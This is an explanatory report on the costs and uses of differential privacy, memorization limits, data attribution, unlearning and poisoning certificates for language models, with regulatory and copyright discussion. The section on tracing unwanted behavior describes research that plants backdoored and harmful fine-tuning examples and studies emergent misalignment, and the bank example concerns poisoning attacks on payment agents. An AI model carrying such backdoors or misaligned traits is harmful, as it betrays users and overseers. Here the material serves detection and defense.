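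In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that high accuracy can require memorizing single examples. Many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types and many rare ones, so a large share of the types in a training set may appear only once. A learner cannot tell from one example whether its type will appear again. But if the tail is long, enough of these types will reappear that ignoring them all would noticeably reduce accuracy.

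Suppose a training set has 10,000 animal photos, 2,000 of which are the only picture of their species, and each of these species will account for one in 20,000 future photos on average. With a small ε, no private algorithm can reliably learn a species from one labelled picture, so it could lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy (2,000 ÷ 20,000).

In 2021, Gavin Brown and colleagues proved a stronger result by constructing prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model has to encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. In one task, the members of a group share a few features and vary at random in the rest. A learner that has seen only one member cannot tell which features the group shares, so it has to remember nearly all of that member's features to recognize the next member.

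How much a real language model must memorize depends on how its data and its users' questions are distributed, so these results do not determine it. They do suggest that a developer could help a private model learn rare types of example by collecting several independent examples of each, if they are available, because the bound weakens as the number of examples grows.

A model can learn general patterns privately with much less loss of accuracy. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a learner that receives random strings and a list of possible languages. If the learner only has to pick the language that fits best, its error falls essentially as fast with differential privacy as without it, for any fixed ε. Producing a new valid string can be harder when δ = 0, because the learner has to know which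 strings are missing from its data, and changing one example can make a string appear or disappear. Allowing a positive δ restores the speed, unless δ is extraordinarily small. The theory assumes a fixed source and an ever-growing number of examples, so every possible string eventually becomes common in the data, but a rare fact in a real training set may never become common.

#### More false statements

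A private model that has failed to learn a fact may still answer a question about it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. Another language model split each text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average share of claims that passed.

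| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science articles created after 2020 | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, although those articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data and did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2. Gemma 2 2B used the same mixture of training data as VaultGemma but is twice as large, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size but used a newer training recipe. Without an ordinary model that matches VaultGemma in both size and training recipe, it is unclear exactly how much of the gap is due to privacy.

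Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including the AI articles from the test. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about those topics were correct. Afterward, the share was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about them. The difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant on these articles, but human reviewers saw a similar pattern. Among the more accurate texts, they found source support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

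Private fine-tuning spread GPT-J's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. It didn't noticeably damage what the model had learned in its non-private pretraining.

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented statements such as "the capital of [place] is [city]" to find out how often a fact has to appear for the model to learn it. They repeated each fact between one and 60 times per pass over the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε ≤ 13 it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total.

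These counts apply only to that small experiment. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2 because its batches of half a million sequences dilute the noise far more. But the experiment shows that noise can keep a model from learning a fact that appears dozens of times.

### How much of the cost comes from worst-case analysis

DP-SGD has to protect against an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows every other training example. Real attackers usually know much less, so some of the noise may protect against attacks that will never happen.

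Ertan and van Dijk calculated part of the cost of this assumption. For one pass over shuffled data in M steps, they prove that at least one of two statements holds:

- The noise multiplier σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M).
- In the worst case, an attacker can keep the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates at or below 1 − ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With 5,000 steps, the noise limit is 0.24. Below that limit, the attacker's error rates can add up to at most 0.55, compared with 1 for blind guessing. The limit falls very slowly as the number of steps grows, to about 0.17 at 23 million. Poisson sampling has the same noise limit, but the leakage proved below it is about a third smaller.

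They also tested how this much noise affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, it lowered an image model's accuracy after 25 passes from 82.2% to 43.4%. On a set of news articles, it lowered a text classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 82.6%. The theorem gives only a minimum, so noise at the limit can still leave a poor guarantee. For the CIFAR-10 run, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

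Private training can achieve higher accuracy than these figures show. Ertan and van Dijk chose the optimizer settings for training without noise, and noise does the most harm when batches are small. With batches of 512, the same image model reached 61.9%. The theorem covers only one pass through the data, and whether it extends to several is an open question. For a single pass at VaultGemma's sampling rate, the noise limit would be about 0.22. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is well above that, so the theorem doesn't explain its low scores.

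Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker and do not conclude that private learning is impossible. Assuming a weaker but realistic attacker might allow less noise, but the improvement may be small. The strongest audits of DP-SGD have come close to the proved ε, so the proof did not greatly overstate the privacy loss, at least in the settings they tested. A better analysis also cannot remove the difficulty of learning rare facts privately. If only one document contains a fact and a model reliably learns it, that document determines the model's answer, whatever attacker the analysis assumes.

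### What voting and attribution cost

A voting ensemble adds no noise but trains each model on less data. Wang and Feizi measured the effect on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. They made the models narrower as the number of shards grew, so the whole ensemble would need about as much computation as one large model.

| Shards | Accuracy | Correct class among the top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
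|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

With 16 shards, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points, and the certificates could cover at most eight changed images. The ensemble took less computation to train than the single model but was nearly six times slower to use. Accuracy fell much less on the easier task of placing the correct class among the top 100, because each model needs less data for that.

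Voting was more accurate than the separate models, and a single model trained on a sixteenth of the images was right only 10.9% of the time. But the gain was too small to make up for weak models, so Wang and Feizi recommend training one model on a small fraction of the data before building an ensemble, to see whether its accuracy is acceptable. If the model needs a tenth of the data to reach that accuracy, the developer can split the data into about ten shards.

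For language models, the loss of capability and the added computation depend on whether the developer splits the pretraining data or only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining ensemble needed for a certificate against 250 added documents would have 501 models of about 26 million parameters each. Together they would have 13 billion parameters, the same as the single model they would replace, so producing a token would take a similar number of operations. Training would take about one five-hundredth as many operations, because each model would be trained only on its own shard. The sacrifice is therefore almost entirely in capability, since a model with 26 million parameters can do very little. Splitting only the fine-tuning data preserves more capability, but running 500 copies of a billion-parameter model takes about 500 times as much computation per request as running one.

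Attribution doesn't change the model, so its capability and speed stay the same, but it requires storage and later computation. The LoRIF index for a model with 70 billion parameters took up about 380 kilobytes per example. At that rate, indexing as many sequences as VaultGemma trained on would take nearly five petabytes. The developer would also have to compute every sequence's gradient once, which takes about as much computation as a full pass of training.

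MAGIC needs about as much computation for each behavior as the training run did. A report on 1,000 questions would therefore take about as much computation as training the model 1,000 more times, and it would still contain only estimates.

### Private fine-tuning on a public base

The most practical compromise is to start from an ordinary pretrained model and apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. The model already has its general abilities, so it has less to learn during fine-tuning, when noise is added.

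In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with four billion parameters, on code from their employer, the software company JetBrains. They trained only a small set of added parameters, using 80,000 examples at ε ≈ 30 for the private model and eight million examples for the non-private one.

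| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Score from a language model acting as judge | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| Success of the membership attack (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Not applicable | 0.901 | 0.606 |

Private fine-tuning kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement, depending on the measure. The attack was much weaker against the privately fine-tuned model, but this may be partly because its training was far shorter and used less data.

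The formal guarantee is very weak. At ε = 30, e^ε is about ten trillion, so the bound permits a nearly perfect attack. For a run of about 156 steps (80,000 examples in batches of 512), Ertan and van Dijk's noise limit is 0.31. Grigorenko and colleagues used less noise, 0.27, so the theorem implies substantial leakage in the worst case. Their test measured only how well one realistic attack performed.

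This compromise leaves the pretraining data without a guarantee, which for Mellum was more than four trillion tokens of public code. That may be acceptable to a company that mainly wants to protect its customers' records, but it doesn't support a claim about every document the model was trained on.

### Private synthetic data

A developer can also use the private records to generate synthetic text with a differential privacy guarantee, then train any number of models on that text by ordinary methods. The same guarantee covers all of those models.

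One way to do this, private evolution, needs no private training at all. *MAPLE* (2026) is a recent variant that adds metadata. The basic method works in rounds:

1. An existing language model writes a set of candidate texts.
2. Each private record votes for the candidate most similar to it.
3. The program adds random noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the highest totals.
4. The language model writes variations of these, and the next round begins.

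Each record has only one vote per round, so a little noise hides its contribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten votes, a candidate needs the support of several dozen records to stand out reliably. Common themes survive this selection, but a detail that appears in one record has almost no effect on which candidates are selected. The synthetic text is therefore a poor substitute for the original records when the developer needs rare cases, such as unusual diseases in medical notes.

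As with private fine-tuning, the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data of the language model that generates the text. The model may reproduce some of that data, which would then appear in the synthetic dataset.

### Protecting outputs instead of weights

If users can see only a model's answers, the developer can add noise to those answers without changing how the model is trained. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy adds only enough noise to hide a secret drawn at random, rather than the amount needed for the worst possible dataset.

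In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) applied PAC privacy to text generation. They made 128 subsets of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, with each article in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a small add-on to GPT-2 for each subset. One subset is chosen at random and kept secret. All 128 versions vote on each token. If they agree, the token reveals nothing about which subset was chosen and needs no noise. If they disagree, the program adds noise to the vote of the version trained on the secret subset, in proportion to the disagreement.

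All the versions agreed on about 83% of tokens, so the system kept 74% of the accuracy that fine-tuning adds. Even after a million tokens, an attacker guessing whether an article was in the secret subset would be right at most 51.08% of the time. Generating text took five times as long as with a single model.

In a comparison with PMixED, which protects outputs with differential privacy, PAC privacy kept 98% of the gain from its ensemble over both 100 tokens and a million. At the same limit on membership guessing, PMixED kept at most 56% of the gain from its own ensemble over 100 tokens and at most 3% over a million, because it has to divide a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens. The test used a small collection of articles, which left PMixED with fewer models than its designers recommend.

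PAC privacy is less demanding because it guarantees less. The guarantee holds on average over the random choice of subset, and only while the weights and the choice stay secret. It also does not limit what one example can make the model output. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a record and forced the 64 versions whose data included it to vote for its secret token. With enough noise, the system produced that token about half of the time, whether or not the chosen version had seen the record, so the output revealed almost nothing about which version had been chosen. Without the forced votes, none of the 128 versions voted for the token. A single memorized record had therefore raised the token's probability from about zero to one half while the privacy guarantee still held.

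## Using the guarantees for privacy duties, deletion and accountability

The planted record in the PAC-private system shows that a guarantee can hold and still leave someone's question unanswered. Four kinds of people are likely to ask a developer about the influence of training data, and each needs different evidence.

| Who asks | What they want to know | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulator | Can anyone get personal data out of the model? | Differential privacy for each person, plus attack tests |
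| Person in the data | Would the model be much the same without my data? | Differential privacy for each person, or retraining |
| Rights holder | Can the model reproduce my work? | Memorization tests, or a limit on outputs |
| Incident investigator | Which data caused this output? | Attribution scores, checked by retraining |

### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when an AI model counts as anonymous. This matters to developers because the GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data, even if the developer collected the training data unlawfully.

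The test requires an insignificant likelihood that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set, and an insignificant likelihood that someone will obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person, against all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model with public weights therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only employees can access.

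The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should look for, but treats no single technique as conclusive. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Developers should document their sources, the attacks they considered, and who tested the model and how. If a regulator cannot confirm from this record that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed its duty of accountability, even if nobody has demonstrated a leak.

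The opinion directs regulators to the latest official guidance on anonymization. The newest draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), appeared in July 2026 for a public consultation that ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). One of the draft's criteria, which is close to the leave-one-out effect, is that nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own records. For example, someone might guess from the statement "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the guess would be the same if nobody had ever asked Connor.

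If nobody can trace how an inference came about, the EDPB suggests running the same process A on the original dataset D and on D′, a copy without any data relating to the person. If the inference works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it does not depend on that person's data.

Nobody could retrain a large model without each person's data in turn, but differential privacy limits in advance how much the results with and without any one person's data can differ. The probability of a given result can still change by a factor of up to e^ε, so a regulator would have to decide how small that factor must be. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the guidelines do not tell readers when to use differential privacy.

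In its draft guide to evaluating differential privacy claims, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and NIST warns that those near the top of this range do not always protect people in practice. A larger δ can also make a procedure look more private by lowering its ε. The same procedure can have ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰ or ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻², so NIST wants developers to publish the original parameters as well. When the final guide came out in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

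### Whether a guarantee per sequence is enough

NIST considers the privacy unit more important than ε in many ways, and calls one person's data the safest default unit. In its example, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. A guarantee that protects each sale separately hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

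NIST advises writing down the two situations an attacker wants to tell apart, then checking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbors. Suppose someone wrote 40 forum posts about an illness, each in a different VaultGemma training sequence, and the attacker wants to know whether this person ever wrote about the illness. The two datasets differ in 40 sequences, and the standard bound already guarantees nothing at 13. If the person had mentioned the illness only once, the full guarantee would apply. VaultGemma's ε therefore gives a useful guarantee only for people who appear rarely in the data, but the EDPB's test has to hold for everyone.

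The EDPB's comparison also uses a larger unit than one person's own writing. D′ leaves out all data relating to the person, including what others wrote, so a guarantee for each author would not be enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, acknowledge that it can also be hard to determine whose personal data a scraped dataset contains.

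A per-sequence guarantee can still be useful in law. Companies that scrape the web often rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interest" clause, which requires them to weigh their interests against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB says measures against memorization can help in this weighing. A developer could present VaultGemma's figure as one such safeguard without claiming that the model is anonymous, and the evidence supports this more modest use.

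In a position paper first released in 2022, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to calling a model "private" when it was trained on web data and then privately fine-tuned. They argued that text on the public web can still cause harm, because people post things without foreseeing how others will use them, or post about someone else. If a model described as private reproduces such text, the public may lose trust in differential privacy, even though the guarantee for the fine-tuning data held.

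They also questioned the evidence that public pretraining makes private learning work well. The "private" data in common tests often resembles the public data, so the results may be too optimistic for medical records or other text that is rare on the web. If the best models are too large to run locally, people may have to send sensitive data to an outside company to use them. A developer can answer the first objection by saying exactly which data the guarantee covers. To answer the others, the developer would need to test on realistic private data and consider where the model runs.

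### Deletion requests

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Removing what a model learned from a document is harder than deleting the stored copy. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm commentary from Privacy World, notes that the EDPB concedes this in its draft on web scraping.

The natural standard for deletion is the model the developer would have gotten by retraining without the document. If the document's leave-one-out effect were zero for every behavior, the existing model would already meet that standard, and the developer would only need to delete the stored copy. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, which produces the same model as retraining, from approximate unlearning, which produces a statistically similar one. Differentially private training provides approximate unlearning from the start, so the developer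 can leave the model as it is if the regulator accepts the value of ε and the privacy unit covers everything the person wants erased.

#### Certified removal

In 2019, Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced certified removal, which corrects a model after a deletion request. The probability of any outcome must then be within a factor of e^ε of what retraining would give. For linear models such as logistic regression, their method works as follows:

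1. Before training, add a small random term to the loss. It will hide small errors later.
2. After a request, calculate the gradient g and the curvature H of the loss on the remaining data, at the current parameters θ.
3. Replace θ with θ − H⁻¹g.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the gradient that is left. If the random term is large enough to hide a gradient of that size, the certificate holds.

Step 3 resembles the influence function but uses the curvature of only the remaining data. For the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, deleting 10 leaves a gradient of 6 at the old mean of 4, and a curvature of 4. The new value is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, which is exactly the mean of the other four numbers, whereas the influence function gave 2.8.

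The result is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In logistic regression, each correction leaves a small error. The limits on these errors add up over successive requests, and the developer has to retrain once the total is too large for the random term to mask. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, the limit grows with the square of the number of records deleted in one step, so deleting ten at once uses about 100 times as much of the allowance as deleting one, while deleting them one after another uses about ten times as much. Sosnin and colleagues warn that certificates of this type can be inaccurate for neural networks.

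#### Retraining one shard

SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, is an exact unlearning method that works for any kind of model. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, it trains a separate model on each shard and combines their answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Training adds each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each slice, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the deleted example was added.

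The savings shrink when many people ask at once. If k requests fall on random shards out of S, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k. With 500 shards:

| Requests | Shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

Differential privacy has the same weakness, since k simultaneous deletions multiply ε by k under the group rule. Deletion requests may also come from people with something in common, such as members of a patients' association after a scandal, and their joint effect on the model could be large.

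A voting certificate cannot replace deletion. It can prove that an answer would stay the same without 100 people's examples, but the models trained on those examples still exist and may still contain their text.

### Copyright and memorization

Rights holders usually care more about whether a model can reproduce their work than about the work's overall influence on the model. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had brought over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that lyrics memorized in a model's parameters are copies under copyright law.

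In the same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model which does not store or reproduce its training photographs is not itself an infringing copy. The two courts applied different laws to different facts, but both rulings depended on what the model had retained. A guarantee for single web pages would have helped little in the Munich case, because well-known lyrics appear on many pages. The guarantee would have to treat each song, including all its copies, as one unit.

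Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a guarantee designed for copyright in 2023. A claim of copying usually requires that the defendant had access to the work, so they compare the model with one that never had access. For each protected work C, they choose a "safe" model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every set E of outputs,

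p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x).

One way to achieve this is to split the works into two halves, train a model on each, and combine the models by giving every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. Each work is then missing from at least one model's training data. Suppose one model outputs a poem half of the time and the other outputs it once in a million attempts. If the lower probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 0.4, the combined model outputs the poem with a probability of 0.000001 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 in a million, which corresponds to k ≈ 1.3.

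Near access-freeness limits only what users can get from the combined model, so anyone who obtained the first of the two models could still extract the poem. Differential privacy also protects against someone who has the weights. Near access-freeness is also one-sided, because it limits how much a work can raise an output's probability but not how much the work can lower it. However, it needs no noise during training.

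Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argued in 2023 that closeness to a safe model is a poor substitute for copyright law. The law lets anyone reuse facts and ideas, and sometimes quote a work, but the combined model would also suppress a fact that appears in only one book. The guarantee can also be too weak. If other pages quote the poem and end up in the second half, neither model is safe. Aloni Cohen showed in 2025 that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. He also proved that differential privacy gives more meaningful copyright protection, provided that no protected work influences more than one training unit, a condition that real web data rarely meets.

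### Tracing unwanted behavior to its data

After a model does something harmful, an investigator needs to find likely causes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for doing this by mixing a small number of harmful or backdoored examples into ordinary instruction data and fine-tuning three models of seven and eight billion parameters on the mixtures. The planted behaviors worked in at least 99% of tests. The method describes each example by the model's internal state just before the reply and by how that state would have to change to produce the reply's first token. It then ranks the training examples by their similarity to the bad output.

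| Planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked | New method | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 98–100% | 6–23% |
| Backdoored examples | 99.9–100% | 3–5% |

These figures are impressive for an investigator looking for suspicious data, but a good similarity search may be enough to find it, because harmful requests look very different from ordinary instructions and backdoored examples share a trigger. The score does not measure what would have happened without the examples.

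In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) checked that by retraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as poor medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Each fine-tuning dataset was half harmless and half bad. They scored every example by its effect on an internal direction that represents a trait such as "evil", instead of its effect on one particular reply. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and retraining on only those examples strengthened it. A much simpler score, which measures only how strongly an example activates the direction, was often about as useful as influence functions and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds.

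Both experiments concern fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and the bad behavior has a clear source. Text learned in pretraining is harder to trace. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on books and had it write a few sentences. They then retrained it without the passages that various attribution methods ranked highest for four of those sentences. Removing the passages their own method chose made the sentences harder for the retrained model to predict than removing those chosen by rival methods. But they point out that free-form text has no correct list of sources, because one sentence can combine facts, style and structure from many places.

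The other guarantees can help an investigator rule out causes. If a payment decision had a certified radius of 20 examples, tampering with 20 or fewer fine-tuning examples cannot explain it. The investigator should then look for a larger attack, a problem in the base model or a fault in the surrounding software.

### Bounded influence and credit

Limiting each example's influence on a model also limits how much credit or blame that example can receive. Suppose an assistant is trained with ε = 0.1 for each author. Ignoring δ, adding one author's work can raise a 1% chance of some answer to at most about 1.1%. A royalty based on that author's leave-one-out effect would be tiny.

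The conflict is weaker for groups. The same guarantee puts no useful limit on the joint effect of 10,000 authors, whose work may well account for most of what the model learned about a subject. A developer could therefore promise that no single author dominates and still pay an association that represents all of them.

Dividing that payment requires a measure other than the leave-one-out effect, which is zero for each of two documents that teach the same fact. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each document's contribution over all the orders in which the documents could arrive. The document that arrives first gets the credit, so each receives half. But if one author posts their document again, they have two of the three copies and their share rises to two thirds, so the method rewards copying. Computing the Shapley value also requires far too much retraining for large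 models.

If a company has certified that no change to any one supplier's data would alter a model's decision, it cannot later blame that decision on one supplier's data. The stronger the guarantee, the more responsibility stays with the company, which chose the data, the training method and how to use the model.

### Three worked choices

The figures below are illustrations, not legal thresholds.

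A hospital fine-tunes a language model on the notes of 20,000 patients. It needs to protect what the notes contain rather than whose they are, so it should ask for differential privacy with a patient as the unit and replacement as the kind of change. A suitable claim is that replacing all of one patient's notes changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 (ε = 1), plus 10⁻⁷ (δ). An attacker who was 50% sure of a diagnosis could then become at most 73% sure of it. δ has to be far below 1 in 20,000, because otherwise a program that published one random patient's notes could satisfy the definition.

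If the hospital expects to release four versions as patients join or ask for deletion, it could give each version ε = 0.25 to keep the total at 1. It should require the supplier to disclose the noise multiplier, the sampling method and the limit on notes per patient, and should also require a code review. Before training, the supplier should add invented patients with several notes each to the data, so that an audit can check for leaks. The hospital should state that its privacy claim does not cover the base model's pretraining data. If the model is useless at ε = 1, the hospital could keep it internal and accept a larger ε alongside other safeguards, but should then stop calling the model anonymous.

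Developers cannot yet train a capable assistant on web data with a formal guarantee for every person on the web. A regulator can instead ask the developer to measure the assistant's memorization of individual passages, with separate results for passages that appear once, ten times and 100 times in the training data. For passages that appear once, the regulator might require the developer to match VaultGemma's result of no verbatim continuations in a million random samples.

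The regulator, not the developer, should choose the samples. Before training, the developer should also insert canaries repeated at each number of copies, and it should provide a search tool that shows which training documents mention a person who complains. These steps would support a claim that the developer has reduced the risk from the attacks it tested, but not a claim that the model is anonymous. A rights holder should ask for the same tests to be run on all known copies of a work together.

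When a bank uses an agent to make payments, the main danger is that someone plants training examples to redirect money. The bank should therefore ask for a poisoning certificate on each payment, stating how many dishonest suppliers of fine-tuning data the decision can withstand. The developer can assign suppliers to shards by name, so that each supplier affects only one model. If 101 models vote to approve or refuse a payment, a result of 71 to 30 is certified against 20 dishonest suppliers. If the vote is closer than that, the agent should stop and ask a person.

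Only the final decision needs a vote, so the agent can do the rest of its work with a single model. The bank should require a commitment, made before training, to the shard assignments, the retraining of a sample of the models, and a stored record of every vote. It should also check who is behind each supplier, since one person could register 21 companies. The certificate does not cover the base model, so the bank still needs ordinary controls outside the model, such as spending limits and a list of approved recipients.
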